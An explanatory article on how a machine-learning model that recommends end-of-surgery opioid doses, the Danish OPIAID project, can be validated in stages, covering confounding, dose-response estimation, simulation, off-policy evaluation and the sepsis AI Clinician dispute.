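# Validating a machine-learning drug-dosing model in stages before it guides treatment

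## What a dosing model does and why it is tested in stages

A dosing recommender is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a drug dose. Researchers have built such models for warfarin, which prevents blood clots, for tacrolimus, which keeps the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, and for several other drugs where a small error in the dose matters. Before clinicians act on a model's suggestions, its developers have to show that the suggested doses are good. They can do this in stages, first on old records, then on new patients whose treatment the model does not affect, and only then on patients whose treatment it helps guide. The Danish project OPIAID has planned such a sequence for a model that suggests how much opioid to give at the end of surgery.

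Near the end of an operation under general anaesthesia, a nurse anaesthetist or anaesthesiologist often gives an opioid such as morphine to control pain on waking. The patient then goes to the post-anaesthesia care unit (PACU), where nurses ask about pain and watch for side effects. Too small a dose leaves the patient in pain, which the nurses treat with further "rescue" doses, while too large a dose causes opioid-related adverse events (ORADEs), which range from nausea, itching and dizziness to sedation and slowed breathing. The clinician has to choose the dose while the patient is still unconscious, before anyone can observe either result. The OPIAID preprint, *Causal Machine Learning for Patient-Level Intraoperative Opioid Dose Prediction* (Andersen, Karlsen and colleagues, 2025), reports that about 300 million operations take place worldwide each year and that 30 to 60% of surgical patients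 have pain or ORADEs in the first 24 hours. Because a patient can have both at once, it defines the optimal dose as the one that minimises pain and adverse events together.

Clinicians often adjust the dose by intuition or experience, and published research helps only modestly. *Patient-Related Predictors of Opioid Use, Pain and Opioid-Related Adverse Events* (Folkersen, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies covering 294,221 patients. Younger patients and patients with chronic pain had a higher risk of moderate to severe pain and used more opioid. Women, and patients in better general health on the anaesthetists' ASA scale, had more nausea and vomiting. A healthy young woman with chronic pain therefore has some characteristics that are reasons for a larger dose and others that are reasons for caution, and the review does not establish how many milgrams to add or subtract for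 each. All but two of the studies had a high risk of bias, so even the direction of some of these associations is uncertain.

### Predicting, imitating and recommending

The phrase "dosing model" can cover three different products, and a good test result for one of them may mean very little for another.

An outcome model predicts what will happen to a patient. *Predicting opioid consumption after surgical discharge* (2025) trained one on 80% of a cohort of 4,267 surgical patients and used the rest to test how well it predicted who would take opioids after going home. The model reached an ROC AUC of 0.84, meaning that, given one patient who took opioids and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who took them 84% of the time. It is intended to help doctors decide who should leave hospital with an opioid prescription, but it outputs only a probability and does not recommend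 a dose.

Choosing a dose from a model's predicted risk can do harm, because the prediction assumes that the patient will receive the treatment similar patients received in the past. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) makes this point about prediction models in general. Suppose anaesthetists have long given larger doses to patients with chronic pain, who therefore woke with no more pain than anyone else. A model trained on those records will correctly predict ordinary pain for the next such patient. An anaesthetist who concludes that an ordinary dose is enough will undertreat that patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a related problem. If a group of patients has historically received poor care, an accurate model predicts poor outcomes for them. If clinicians then withhold an effective treatment because of that prediction,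 the outcomes stay poor and the prediction comes true, so checking the model's accuracy again would not reveal the problem.

An imitation model predicts the dose that a clinician would have given. It is comparatively easy to build and score because the record already contains that dose for every patient. But the score measures how closely the model matches past practice, which varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. Tran, Wetterslev and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Profession, Experience and Geographical Region*, analysed a survey in which 2,025 Danish anaesthesia staff chose doses for the same written cases. In the end-of-surgery cases, anaesthesiologists chose on average 0.04 mg/kg less than nurse anaesthetists, in morphine equivalents (the amount of morphine with the same effect). Respondents in the North Denmark Region chose 0.07 mg/kg more than the national average of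 0.32. For a 70 kg patient, that is about 5 mg more than the average of 22 mg. Fewer than half of those invited replied, and the doses they chose in a questionnaire may differ from those they give in theatre. Still, the cases were identical, so differences between patients cannot explain the gap. A model trained to imitate these clinicians would learn some blend of their habits without learning which ones leave patients better off.

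The same difficulty arises when a model chooses between drugs. *Multi-label auxiliary decision-making model for pharmacotherapy of ischemic stroke* (2026) describes a system that selects drug classes from the records of a single Chinese hospital, and warns that the system may have fitted that hospital's prescribing protocols.

A recommender has a harder task than an outcome model, because it must predict how a patient would fare under each of several doses and then choose the dose with the best result. Statisticians call the first part prediction under intervention. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stratified Causal Inference for Intensive Care Unit Risk Prediction*, attempted it for two anaesthetic drugs, fentanyl and propofol, by modelling how different combinations of doses would change the need for intensive care after surgery. OPIAID's algorithm is also a recommender, which predicts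 pain and ORADEs across a range of doses and picks the dose with the lowest weighted total. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that developers of such models also need data on every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, although an outcome model can predict well without such data.

### The state of opioid dosing tools, and the OPIAID project

*Decision Support Tools for Adjusting Perioperative Opioid Dosing* (Sunde, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review from the OPIAID group, searched the literature up to August 2025 and found no working system for recommending opioid doses around surgery. Eleven of its 19 studies tested nociception monitors, which estimate an anaesthetised patient's response to painful stimuli. The pooled randomised trials among these showed no significant effect on pain, opioid use or adverse events in the first 24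 hours.

The other eight studies concerned models that predicted how much opioid a patient would need after surgery. Their R² ranged from 0.100 to 0.313. R² is the share of the variation between patients that a model's predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone. Even the best model left more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Sunde and colleagues judged all eight studies to be at high risk of bias. They classed one of the eight as an impact study, but concluded that none of the models had undergone clinical testing and that none gave advice on the best dose.

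Models that predict pain itself have done somewhat better, though not reliably. *Prognostic clinical prediction models for acute post-surgical pain in adults*, another systematic review, reports ROC AUCs from 0.61 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and again a high risk of bias in every model.

Individual dosing may still be feasible despite the low R² values. The amount of opioid a patient receives on the ward presumably depends on the nurse and the patient's willingness to ask, as well as on need, and no model can predict those first two factors from a surgical record. The review does establish that OPIAID has no proven tool to build on or outperform.

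OPIAID stands for perioperative opioid algorithms for individualized dosing. Researchers from Bispebjerg Hospital, the Copenhagen Trial Unit at Rigshospitalet, Aarhus University and the IT University of Copenhagen posted its preprint in August 2025. The project aims to develop a separate algorithm for each phase of care around an operation, and the group has described a validation plan for the one that covers the end-of-surgery dose. The preprint reports 895,000 operations performed between 2017 and 2023 in the Capital Region of Denmark and Zealand, with more than 50 variables drawn from the regions' shared electronic record system. *External Validation of an Algorithm to Guide Opioid Administration* (Karlsen, Sunde and colleagues, 2025), the project's journal protocol, reports 1.1 million procedures. The two counts may reflect different extracts of the database or different exclusions.

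The group trains eight types of model on these records. Some are old and simple. For example, multinomial logistic regression adds up weighted patient characteristics, naïve Bayes treats each characteristic as separate evidence, and k-nearest neighbour looks up the most similar past patients. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, and random forests and extreme gradient boosting combine many such trees. The other two are a support vector machine and an artificial neural network. Trying several types is sensible because nobody can know beforehand which will suit the data.

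The journal protocol and the preprint differ on which two candidates then go forward to external validation. In the protocol, they are the two most accurate of the eight models. In the preprint, they are the two best of three methods: the eight models together, a rule-based calculation, and an analysis of recovery times, so the rule-based calculation could go forward. As of early December 2026, the group appears to have published no performance figures from either the internal or the external validation.

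### Four stages and the question each one answers

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as the development data, the records used to train it and choose its settings. External validation tests the finished model on patients from another time, place or setting. In prospective validation, investigators fix the model first and then collect data as patients receive care. An external validation can be prospective, as OPIAID's is, or it can use old records from a different hospital.

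**Internal comparison.** The developers train candidate models and compare them on a test set of records kept out of training. They want to know which candidate predicts best for patients it has not learned from, and whether any candidate improves on a simple rule. They then adjust the models and compare again, often many times. A faulty comparison harms no patient directly, because the records describe past treatment, but it can lead to harm later if it lets a weak model advance.

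After many rounds of adjustment, the leading model may be ahead partly because of chance features of the test set. Developers can check for this by setting aside another portion of the records, called the retention set (5% in OPIAID's case), and using it only once, at the end, to see whether the score holds up on records that played no part in choosing the model. If they skip this step, or look at the retention set early and keep adjusting, they may plan the next study around an overestimate of the model's accuracy. Even when done properly, the check only measures accuracy on patients from the same hospitals, with the same record system and dosing habits.

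**External validation in silent running.** The locked model produces recommendations for current patients, but the clinicians treating them do not see the output. In OPIAID's plan, clinicians dose 656 adults as usual (the preprint gives 700), and the investigators later compare those doses with the algorithm's. This stage shows whether the model's performance carries over to new patients, and experience with tacrolimus suggests that it often does not. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* (2026), a review of 115 studies, found only ten that reported external validation. It also describes an evaluation of 16 published models for kidney recipients, in which fewer than half of the predictions fell within 30% of the measured value. Predictions improved when the evaluators added two or three earlier blood levels from the same patient, which is not possible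 for a single dose given before the patient wakes.

Silent running can also expose practical faults that don't show up in old records. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists inputs that arrive late or not at all and patterns of missing data that change in real time. A model that needs the patient's last blood pressure is of little use if the reading enters the record an hour after the decision. Without this stage, a live model could repeat the same error in every patient of a certain type. Software that doses too generously affects a whole hospital, more people than one anaesthetist making the same mistake, and with opioids the worst result is that patients stop breathing adequately.

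**A live test against usual care.** Clinicians now see the model's recommendation, and the investigators test whether patients do better than under current practice. A silent trial cannot show this, because patients receive the clinician's dose and nobody observes what the recommended dose would have done. This is also the first stage at which clinicians' responses to the advice affect the results. They may ignore good advice or follow bad advice too readily (automation bias). *From algorithms to action* predicts that many accurate outcome models will fail to show any value in cluster randomised trials, which assign whole wards or hospitals to use a tool or go without it. This stage comes last mainly because its failures affect patients, but also because of cost. *AI as an intervention* (2025) notes that randomised trials are expensive and that developers should first get what they can from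 existing data and silent trials.

Other plans have more stages. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) proposes six, including external validation on other hospitals' data before silent running, a small study of how clinicians use the tool before the randomised trial, and surveillance after deployment. OPIAID combines external validation and silent running. This saves time, but if the results are poor, the investigators may find it harder to tell whether the patients or the data differed.

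Few dosing models have completed every stage of testing. In *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (2025), a systematic review, 78.6% of the studies were retrospective and only 21.4% reported any safety data. *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?* (2026), which covers drugs with a narrow margin between too low and too high a dose, found mostly retrospective, single-centre studies and concluded that the evidence does not yet support routine use.

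An error in the rules used to judge OPIAID's recommendations could go unnoticed through its first three stages. External validation compares each recommendation with a "calculated optimal dose", which a fixed set of rules derives from how the patient responded to the dose actually given. Internal validation uses the same rules for one of its comparisons. If the rules set the dose slightly too high, a model that agrees with them will look accurate on the test set, the retention set and the new cohort, and the first sign of the error would be drowsiness and nausea in patients during the live test.

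## Estimating the best dose from records of other doses

Suppose a patient received 10 mg of morphine at the end of an operation and woke with a pain score of 4 out of 10 and some nausea. The record contains that result, but not the pain and nausea the same patient would have had after 5 mg or 15 mg. Statisticians call these missing results counterfactual outcomes. If a model recommends 15 mg for this patient, the record lacks the outcome needed to confirm or refute the recommendation.

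When the choice is between a drug and no drug, each patient has one missing outcome, but when the choice is among doses, each has practically infinitely many. Bockel-Rickermann, Vanderschueren and colleagues make this point in *Sources of Gain* (2024), from which OPIAID takes its formulation of the problem. For a drug that patients take for months, such as warfarin, clinicians can partly get around the missing outcomes by trying one dose, measuring the effect and trying another. They can't do this with the dose given before a patient wakes from an operation, because the patient wakes only once. Rescue doses in the PACU suggest what that first dose should have been, and OPIAID's rules use them to set a reference dose. The reference dose is only an estimate, because 5 mg given to a patient already in pain may not have the effect that an extra 5 mg would have had before waking.

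### From predicted outcomes to a recommended dose

Andersen and colleagues start with two predictions. One model learns from past operations how pain varies with the drug, the dose and the characteristics of the patient and the operation, and another model does the same for ORADEs. In their notation the pain model is

Y_pain = f_pain(T, D, X) + ε

where T is the drug (at first only morphine), D is the dose in milligrams, X stands for the characteristics and ε is the variation that the model cannot explain. Because the dose is one of the inputs, the developers can hold a patient's characteristics fixed, vary the dose and obtain a predicted pain score at each value. The result is a conditional average dose-response curve, which gives the average outcome at each dose among patients who share those characteristics. Two patients with identical records therefore get identical recommendations, even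 if one of them tolerates morphine badly.

The next step combines the two predictions into a single number, the utility:

U = −(w_pain × pain + w_ORADE × severity)

The weights w_pain and w_ORADE express how much each harm matters. The minus sign means that a higher U is better, so the algorithm recommends the dose with the highest U. The following made-up patient shows how much the recommended dose depends on the weights.

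| Dose | Predicted pain | Predicted ORADE severity | U with equal weights | U with pain weighted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg | 6 | 1 | −7 | −13 |
| 10 mg | 4 | 2 | −6 | −10 |
| 15 mg | 2.5 | 4 | −6.5 | −9 |

When pain and ORADEs have equal weights, the algorithm recommends 10 mg. Doubling the pain weight raises the recommendation to 15 mg, even though the predictions stay the same. With the ORADE weight fixed at 1, the algorithm recommends 15 mg when the pain weight is above about 1.33 and 5 mg when it is below 0.5.

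Data on past operations cannot determine the right weights, because the weights express a clinical judgment about how much nausea a given amount of pain relief is worth. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians and patients will make this trade-off differently, and their preprint gives no values for the weights. The formula also involves less visible judgments. Pain is scored from 0 to 10, but the ORADEs include both graded symptoms such as nausea and yes-or-no events such as vomiting, and someone has to combine these into one severity score. If that score can only reach 4, "equal" weights favour pain relief. In the formula, a fall in pain from 9 to 8 also counts as much as a fall from 3 to 2. And because the formula uses averages, a rare disaster can have almost no effect on the result. A 1 in 200 chance of dangerously slow breathing, scored at 10, adds only 0.05 to the predicted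 severity.

Validation therefore has to examine the weights along with the predictions. OPIAID already plans to collect some relevant evidence from its new patients. The day after surgery, investigators will ask those who had pain or ORADEs to rate, from 0 to 10, how badly each affected their recovery. *The OPIAID Zone Tool as a composite outcome for postoperative pain management*, by Karlsen, Tran and colleagues from the same group, proposes a scoring system and chart that show pain and ORADEs together. Any such score also has weights that need to be justified. A simpler check is to rerun the algorithm over a plausible range of weights and count the patients whose recommended dose changes by a clinically important amount. If there are many, the developers have to show that their weights match what patients want before the accuracy of the predictions matters much.

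### Three assumptions about the records

The method treats the difference in outcome between similar patients who received 10 mg and 15 mg as the effect of the extra 5 mg. Andersen and colleagues list three assumptions this requires (causal consistency, no hidden confounders and data overlap), and each can fail in ordinary opioid practice.

Consistency means that the outcome recorded after a 10 mg dose is the outcome the patient would have had if the algorithm had set the dose at 10 mg. This fails when "10 mg" covers several different treatments. OPIAID expresses all opioids in morphine equivalents, but Danish clinicians use different opioids differently. In *Intraoperative opioid administrations, rescue doses in the post-anaesthesia care unit* (2025), the first report from the Danish survey of anaesthesia staff, Tran, Wetterslev and colleagues found that 44% of respondents preferred fentanyl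 and 36% morphine for preventing pain after surgery. Of those who preferred fentanyl, 72% started it during or soon after induction and adjusted the dose during the operation. Several small doses of fentanyl over two hours and one injection of morphine near the end may add up to the same number of morphine equivalents and still leave patients in different states on waking. A model that pools them will predict the outcome of a mixture of treatments that no patient received. OPIAID has extra rules for fentanyl when it calculates the reference dose, which suggests that the group knows of the problem. However, those rules do not change what the prediction models learn.

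The assumption of no hidden confounders is that the record includes everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. But anaesthetists give larger doses to patients they expect to have more pain, and their reasons for expecting it may not be recorded. Suppose raising the dose from 10 to 15 mg lowers every patient's pain score by 1.5 points. Most patients would score 4 after 10 mg and 2.5 after 15 mg. A minority who feel pain more strongly would score 7 after 10 mg and 5.5 after 15 mg. Before surgery, these patients mention that their last operation was very painful, but nobody writes it down. The anaesthetist gives them 15 mg and everyone else 10 mg. The database now contains an average pain score of 4 after 10 mg and 5.5 after 15 mg, so the model learns that the larger dose makes pain worse. Because the larger dose also causes more ORADEs, no choice of weights will make the algorithm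 recommend 15 mg to anyone, including the patients who need it most.

The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If anaesthetists give smaller doses to patients who look frail, large doses go mainly to robust people who tolerate them, and the model will underestimate the danger of a large dose for a frail patient whose frailty is not in the record. Similarly, when a surgeon injects local anaesthetic, the patient has less pain and receives a smaller opioid dose. If the record omits the injection, small opioid doses will look more effective than they are.

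The survey asked respondents for the four factors that most influenced their choice of dose. They most often named age (82%), chronic pain (69%), opioid use before surgery (54%), type of surgery (52%) and body weight (51%). A hospital database should contain age, weight and type of surgery for nearly everyone, but it is more likely to miss chronic pain and opioids taken at home. *Variation in Intraoperative Opioid Administration by Patient, Clinician, and Hospital Contribution* adds nerve blocks and other painkillers to the list of overlapping influences, but the data alone cannot show that the list is complete.

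Overlap means that patients of every kind had some chance of receiving every dose under consideration. Disagreement among Danish clinicians helps provide it. In the survey's end-of-surgery cases, the width of the middle half of the chosen doses varied from 10.4 to 15.2 mg, depending on the case. This variation is a nuisance for an imitation model, but it means that similar patients receive different doses for reasons unrelated to their needs, roughly as in a randomised trial. It does not cover every combination of patient and dose. Respondents gave less to older patients with serious illness, and few clinicians would give 20 mg of morphine to a frail 85-year-old. A model can still make a prediction for that combination, but the prediction will be based on younger or healthier patients, or on the shape of the dose-response curve at lower doses.

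### Why accurate predictions can lead to wrong doses

A model can predict almost perfectly at the doses clinicians gave and still recommend the wrong dose. Take 100 patients like the one in the table, 99 of whom received 5 or 10 mg and one of whom received 15 mg. Suppose the model makes no error at 5 or 10 mg, but at 15 mg it predicts an ORADE severity of 3 when the true value is 4. Its average error across the 100 patients is only 0.01 points. But with equal weights, the predicted U at 15 mg is −5.5 instead of −6.5, so the algorithm recommends 15 mg for all 100. Choosing the dose with the highest predicted U makes such mistakes more likely, because underestimating a dose's harms raises its predicted U.

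Testing the model on held-out patients does not reliably reveal these errors, because the held-out records have the same shortage of patients at 15 mg, and if hidden confounding distorted the training records, it distorted the held-out ones in the same way. The model that learned that morphine increases pain would predict new patients' pain well as long as anaesthetists kept dosing as before.

Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues investigated where the errors in dose-response models come from. They used artificial datasets, in which a formula generates each patient's outcome at every dose, so they could compare the predicted curve with the true one. The nearly 1,500 experiments covered eight types of model and four widely used datasets. They first assigned doses evenly and at random, then made the data more realistic one step at a time. For instance, they made some doses rarer across the whole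 population before letting the dose depend on the patient's characteristics, which introduces confounding.

On the dataset they studied most closely, most of the increase in error came from making some doses rare. The error of a standard neural network, measured as the average squared distance between the predicted and true curves, rose from 3.20 to 5.33 when some doses were made rare, and was 5.30 after confounding of the dose was added. For gradient boosting, one of OPIAID's eight methods, the error rose from 0.88 to 1.14 and was 1.13 after confounding was added. Errors were largest at the doses with the fewest training patients. A simple regression tree, with a final error of 0.56, did about as well as the best of the networks designed for dose-response problems, at 0.60. This gives some support for including simple methods among OPIAID's candidates.

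These results do not show that confounding is a minor worry in general, because it increased the error of every model in a new dataset where some patients improved with a larger dose and others got worse. Opioid patients may well differ in this way, since an extra 5 mg can relieve one patient's pain but mostly make another vomit. Every confounder in these datasets was also among the inputs available to the models, so the experiments tested only confounding that a model could in principle correct. They do not show how the models would perform with unrecorded confounders, such as something said in a conversation that nobody wrote down.

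Developers can see where the data are thin by dividing the doses into ranges, estimating each patient's probability of receiving a dose in each range, and plotting those probabilities for different types of patient. Where the probability is close to zero, the predicted outcome is an extrapolation. Even a large database may include few patients of a given type who received a given dose. Suppose 2% of OPIAID's 895,000 operations, or 17,900, involved patients of a certain frail type. If only one in a thousand of those patients received more than 20 mg, the effect of such doses would have to be estimated from about 18 people. An overlap plot also covers only recorded characteristics, such as age, weight and type of surgery, so it can miss even large differences in what the anaesthetist noticed at the bedside.

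A natural response to a gap is to stop the algorithm from recommending any dose that clinicians rarely gave to similar patients. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) describes a strict version, in which the model cannot recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, if no patient in the same condition received one. For opioids, this caution makes sense at the upper end of the dose range. But it limits the algorithm to doses already in use, so if clinicians everywhere underdose a certain type of patient, the algorithm will not detect this.

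### Simulated patients with a known best dose

In a simulation, the developers write the rules that turn a dose into an outcome, so they know the exact best dose for each simulated patient and can score the model's recommendation against it. Bockel-Rickermann and colleagues scored the accuracy of the whole dose-response curve. That is a slightly different measure, because a model can be wrong about most of the curve and still find its best point.

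In *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes* (2026), Meir, Linial and colleagues scored the selected dose of propofol, the drug anaesthetists most often inject to put patients to sleep. They took the age, sex, height, weight and prior opioid treatment of 12,155 real patients from an American hospital database and simulated each patient's response to several doses. The responses they treated as true came from an existing pharmacokinetic model, a set of equations for how a drug spreads through the body and leaves it, which other researchers had fitted to about 1,000 people. The best dose was the one that brought the simulated concentration in the brain closest to an age-dependent target.

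The researchers then used three methods to estimate that dose. One was an older, simpler pharmacokinetic model fitted to 24 healthy adults. Another was a neural network that learned only from the simulated data. The third, a hybrid, kept the older model's equations and added neural networks to correct them. The researchers excluded everyone over 60 or with a body mass index (BMI) above 30 from the training data, then tested the methods on three groups: patients like those in training, patients who exceeded only one limit, and patients who exceeded both. They scored each method by the percentage difference between the dose it selected and the simulator's best dose.

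The neural network did best among patients like those it had trained on. The hybrid had the lowest error in both of the other groups, and the neural network was the worst of the three methods among patients who were both older and heavier. If the researchers had tested only on patients from the training population, they would have picked the neural network without seeing that it did worse than the hybrid on other patients. OPIAID's internal comparison could lead to the same mistake, because its candidates include flexible methods and its test set comes from the same hospitals as its training data.

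The study's results also depend on the assumptions in its simulation. Meir and colleagues assumed that no unrecorded factor influenced the dose, so their test could not reveal the harm such a factor does. For patients aged 55 or more, every method had to choose between 1.0 and 1.5 mg/kg, so none could miss the best dose by more than 50%. The score measures agreement with only one simulator. The older pharmacokinetic model, which did worst in two of the three groups, is built into pumps that anaesthetists use today. The ranking might have been different if that model had been used as the ground truth.

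A simulation for OPIAID would have to specify how pain and nausea respond to morphine, which is much less certain than how drug concentrations do. Its designers could start with the characteristics of real patients, write several plausible sets of dose-response rules, and assign doses roughly as clinicians do, while also letting a factor such as expected pain influence the dose. They would then hide that factor from the model and measure how far its recommendations moved from the best dose. Loss of utility would be a better score than the error in milligrams. In the table, with equal weights, 5 mg and 15 mg are both 5 mg away from the best dose, but 15 mg lowers the patient's utility by half a point and 5 mg lowers it by a whole point. Doing well under several sets of rules would be useful evidence for a model, but a model that fails under all of them is not worth testing on new patients.

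Simulations can also expose faults that tests on old records miss. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a diabetes simulator to study models that choose a series of treatments. Researchers commonly train such models on data sorted into fixed time intervals, but models trained this way performed much worse once they were treating simulated patients. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a further account of the work, reports that standard retrospective tests could not detect the weakness when the test data were sorted the same way. OPIAID recommends a single dose, so the problem does not apply to it directly. However, giving fentanyl in small amounts throughout an operation involves a series of decisions, which OPIAID's data reduce to one total.

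### Reweighting old records, and the dispute over sepsis

Another approach uses the real outcomes of patients who happened to receive the dose the algorithm would have recommended. Statisticians call a rule for choosing treatments a policy, and estimating the results of one policy from patients treated under another is called off-policy evaluation.

Suppose the algorithm would give 15 mg to 1,000 past patients, and clinicians gave about 15 mg to 50 of them. The outcomes of those 50 are evidence about the policy. But they are not a fair sample if clinicians gave 15 mg to 10% of the younger patients and only 2% of the older ones. The method corrects for this by giving each patient a weight w, equal to the probability of the dose under the new policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' practice. A younger patient who received 15 mg gets a weight of 1/0.10 = 10, and an older one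 gets 1/0.02 = 50. Patients who received a clearly different dose get a weight of zero. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the utilities that followed:

V = Σ wᵢUᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The main attraction of weighted importance sampling is that it needs no dose-response curve, but it requires accurate probabilities of clinicians choosing each dose and a record that contains the reasons for their choices.

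The best-known dispute about the method concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a system to choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors. The system sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and chose one of 25 dose combinations, with 90-day survival as the goal. Under weighted importance sampling, its policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' practice.

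Jeter, Josef and colleagues criticized the work in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They noticed that in the original results, a policy of giving no drugs also outscored the clinicians in most of the 500 repetitions, although withholding all treatment from patients with sepsis is plainly bad medicine. They traced this result to the weighting, because the method estimates the value of a no-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these were mostly the least ill. They argued that the AI Clinician benefited in a similar way, since when a policy differs from the clinicians' practice in the hardest cases, those patients' deaths are not counted against it.

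In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues accepted this explanation for the no-drug policy's score but rejected it for the AI Clinician's. They pointed out that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave on average, so its score could not have come from healthy, untreated patients. They had also restricted it to doses that clinicians gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended treatment.

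The reply shows that the AI Clinician was not effectively a no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were otherwise like the rest. A method that can rank no treatment above intensive care needs support from another kind of evidence. The 5% figure is also less reassuring than it looks. In nearly a third of the states, the recommended treatment was no more common than that. The weights also multiply over a patient's stay, which lasted about 14 four-hour steps on average. Even if clinicians had agreed with the policy half the time at each step, independently of the step before, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

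Other parts of the critique were weaker. Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended nothing. But they had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both types of drug. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that one patient from another model proved little about theirs. The critics had a better case about the four-hour periods. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within four hours, and the summary of that period would make it look as if the drug went to someone with normal blood pressure. Sun and Tang later found in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2026) that policies learned with steps of one or two hours performed best overall. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready for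 patients, and its developers called it "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly.

The effective sample size, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ², measures how much evidence supports a weighted estimate. It is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide about as much information. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports it for several sepsis policies on 500 held-out patients. For one learned policy it was 1.0 because a single patient held 499.9 of the 500 units of weight, so the policy's estimated value was in effect that patient's outcome.

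Weighting suits OPIAID better, because it makes only one decision per patient and the weights are not multiplied together. Evaluators still have to decide how close to the recommended dose counts as a match. A narrow band leaves few patients, while a wide one mixes doses with different effects. Some researchers therefore add a prediction model to the weights. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), another sepsis study, reports such a "doubly robust" estimate alongside estimates that use only weights. For a single dose, the doubly robust estimate starts from the predicted utility of the recommended dose for every patient, then corrects it using the weighted prediction errors among patients who received that dose. In large samples it is right if either the predictions or the weights are right, but hidden confounding makes both wrong.

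Developers should not report the utility that the algorithm predicts for its own recommendations as if it were a result. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) compared a treatment model's own estimates of its value with those of a separately fitted evaluation, across about 450 training runs on data from stroke patients. The model's own estimates were 5 to 131 times larger.

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020), from the team behind the AI Clinician, also compared doses with doctors' judgment. Three consultants read the records of 10 patients and said what doses they would give and how sure they were. About 23% of the original AI Clinician's vasopressor doses fell outside what any of the three considered plausible, against 3% for a newer model and 3% for the treatment the patients actually received. For fluids, the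 actual treatment fell outside most often, at 13%. Three doctors and 10 patients make a very small test, and agreement with doctors is the standard for a model built to imitate them. Still, experts can catch an absurd dose that a weighted average would hide, and the test would be cheap to repeat for opioids.

### Testing how much an unrecorded factor could matter

Since no test on the records can rule out hidden confounding, the remaining option is to ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. A common measure is the E-value. If patients on one dose had a risk of severe pain RR times that of patients on another, with RR above 1, then

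E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a doubled risk, E is about 3.4. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference only if, after accounting for the recorded characteristics, it were associated with both the dose and severe pain by risk ratios of at least 3.4 each. Anaesthetists would have to judge whether such a factor exists. A history of severe pain after surgery might conceivably be that strong.

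Rhee's study shows the risk of relying on the E-value alone. Rhee used data on 44,894 patients from a Korean stroke registry to train a model that chose drugs to prevent further clots. In one analysis, the model's policy appeared to improve on the physicians' choices by 0.0101, on a scale where the full range of disability spans roughly one unit. This gain was tiny but statistically strong (p = 0.0002), and its approximate E-value of 18.37 would normally suggest that no plausible hidden factor could explain it. Rhee then subtracted from each patient's outcome the part that was predictable from their condition on arrival. The gain shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.29). Much of the apparent benefit had come from how ill the patients were to begin with. The E-value did not reveal this because it concerns factors missing from the record, and the patients' initial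 condition was recorded. Rhee estimates that the subtraction may also remove up to about 27% of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain the 75% fall in the gain.

The same error can arise with pain scores, because some operations hurt more than others whatever the dose, and clinicians give larger doses for the more painful ones. OPIAID's developers could also subtract the pain they would expect from the patient and operation alone, then check whether the recommended doses still have an advantage.

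Andersen and colleagues plan to use simulation studies and sensitivity analysis, but their preprint does not describe the design of either. An E-value for the average patient would be of limited use, because a recommender can be right on average and wrong for many individuals. The developers could instead calculate, for each patient, the smallest error in predicted pain or ORADEs that would change the recommended dose. For the patient in the table, with equal weights, an error of just over half a point at 15 mg would change it.

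## Comparing the model with rules, proxy outcomes and simpler predictions

An error of half a point on the pain scale, or 3 mg in a recommended dose, is hard to judge without knowing how large an error a simpler method would make. If anaesthetists in a hospital nearly always give between 8 and 12 mg, guessing 10 mg every time will rarely be wrong by more than 2 mg. A neural network with errors just as large has learned nothing useful from its 50 variables. Developers therefore compare a new model with a benchmark, a simpler method tested on the same patients and scored in the same way.

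The complex model should outperform simpler methods by a clear margin, because it costs more to run and its faults are harder to find. An anaesthetist can check a dose per kilogram in a few seconds, but cannot check the combined output of several hundred decision trees. The model also depends on dozens of fields in the record, any of which may be empty or change meaning after a software update. The size of the margin is a clinical question. In the follow-up to the Danish survey, Tran and colleagues treated 0.03 mg/kg as the smallest relevant difference in dose, which is about 2 mg for a 70 kg patient. By that standard, coming 0.3 mg closer to the right dose than a rule of thumb does not justify the model's complexity, even if the database is large enough to make the difference statistically significant.

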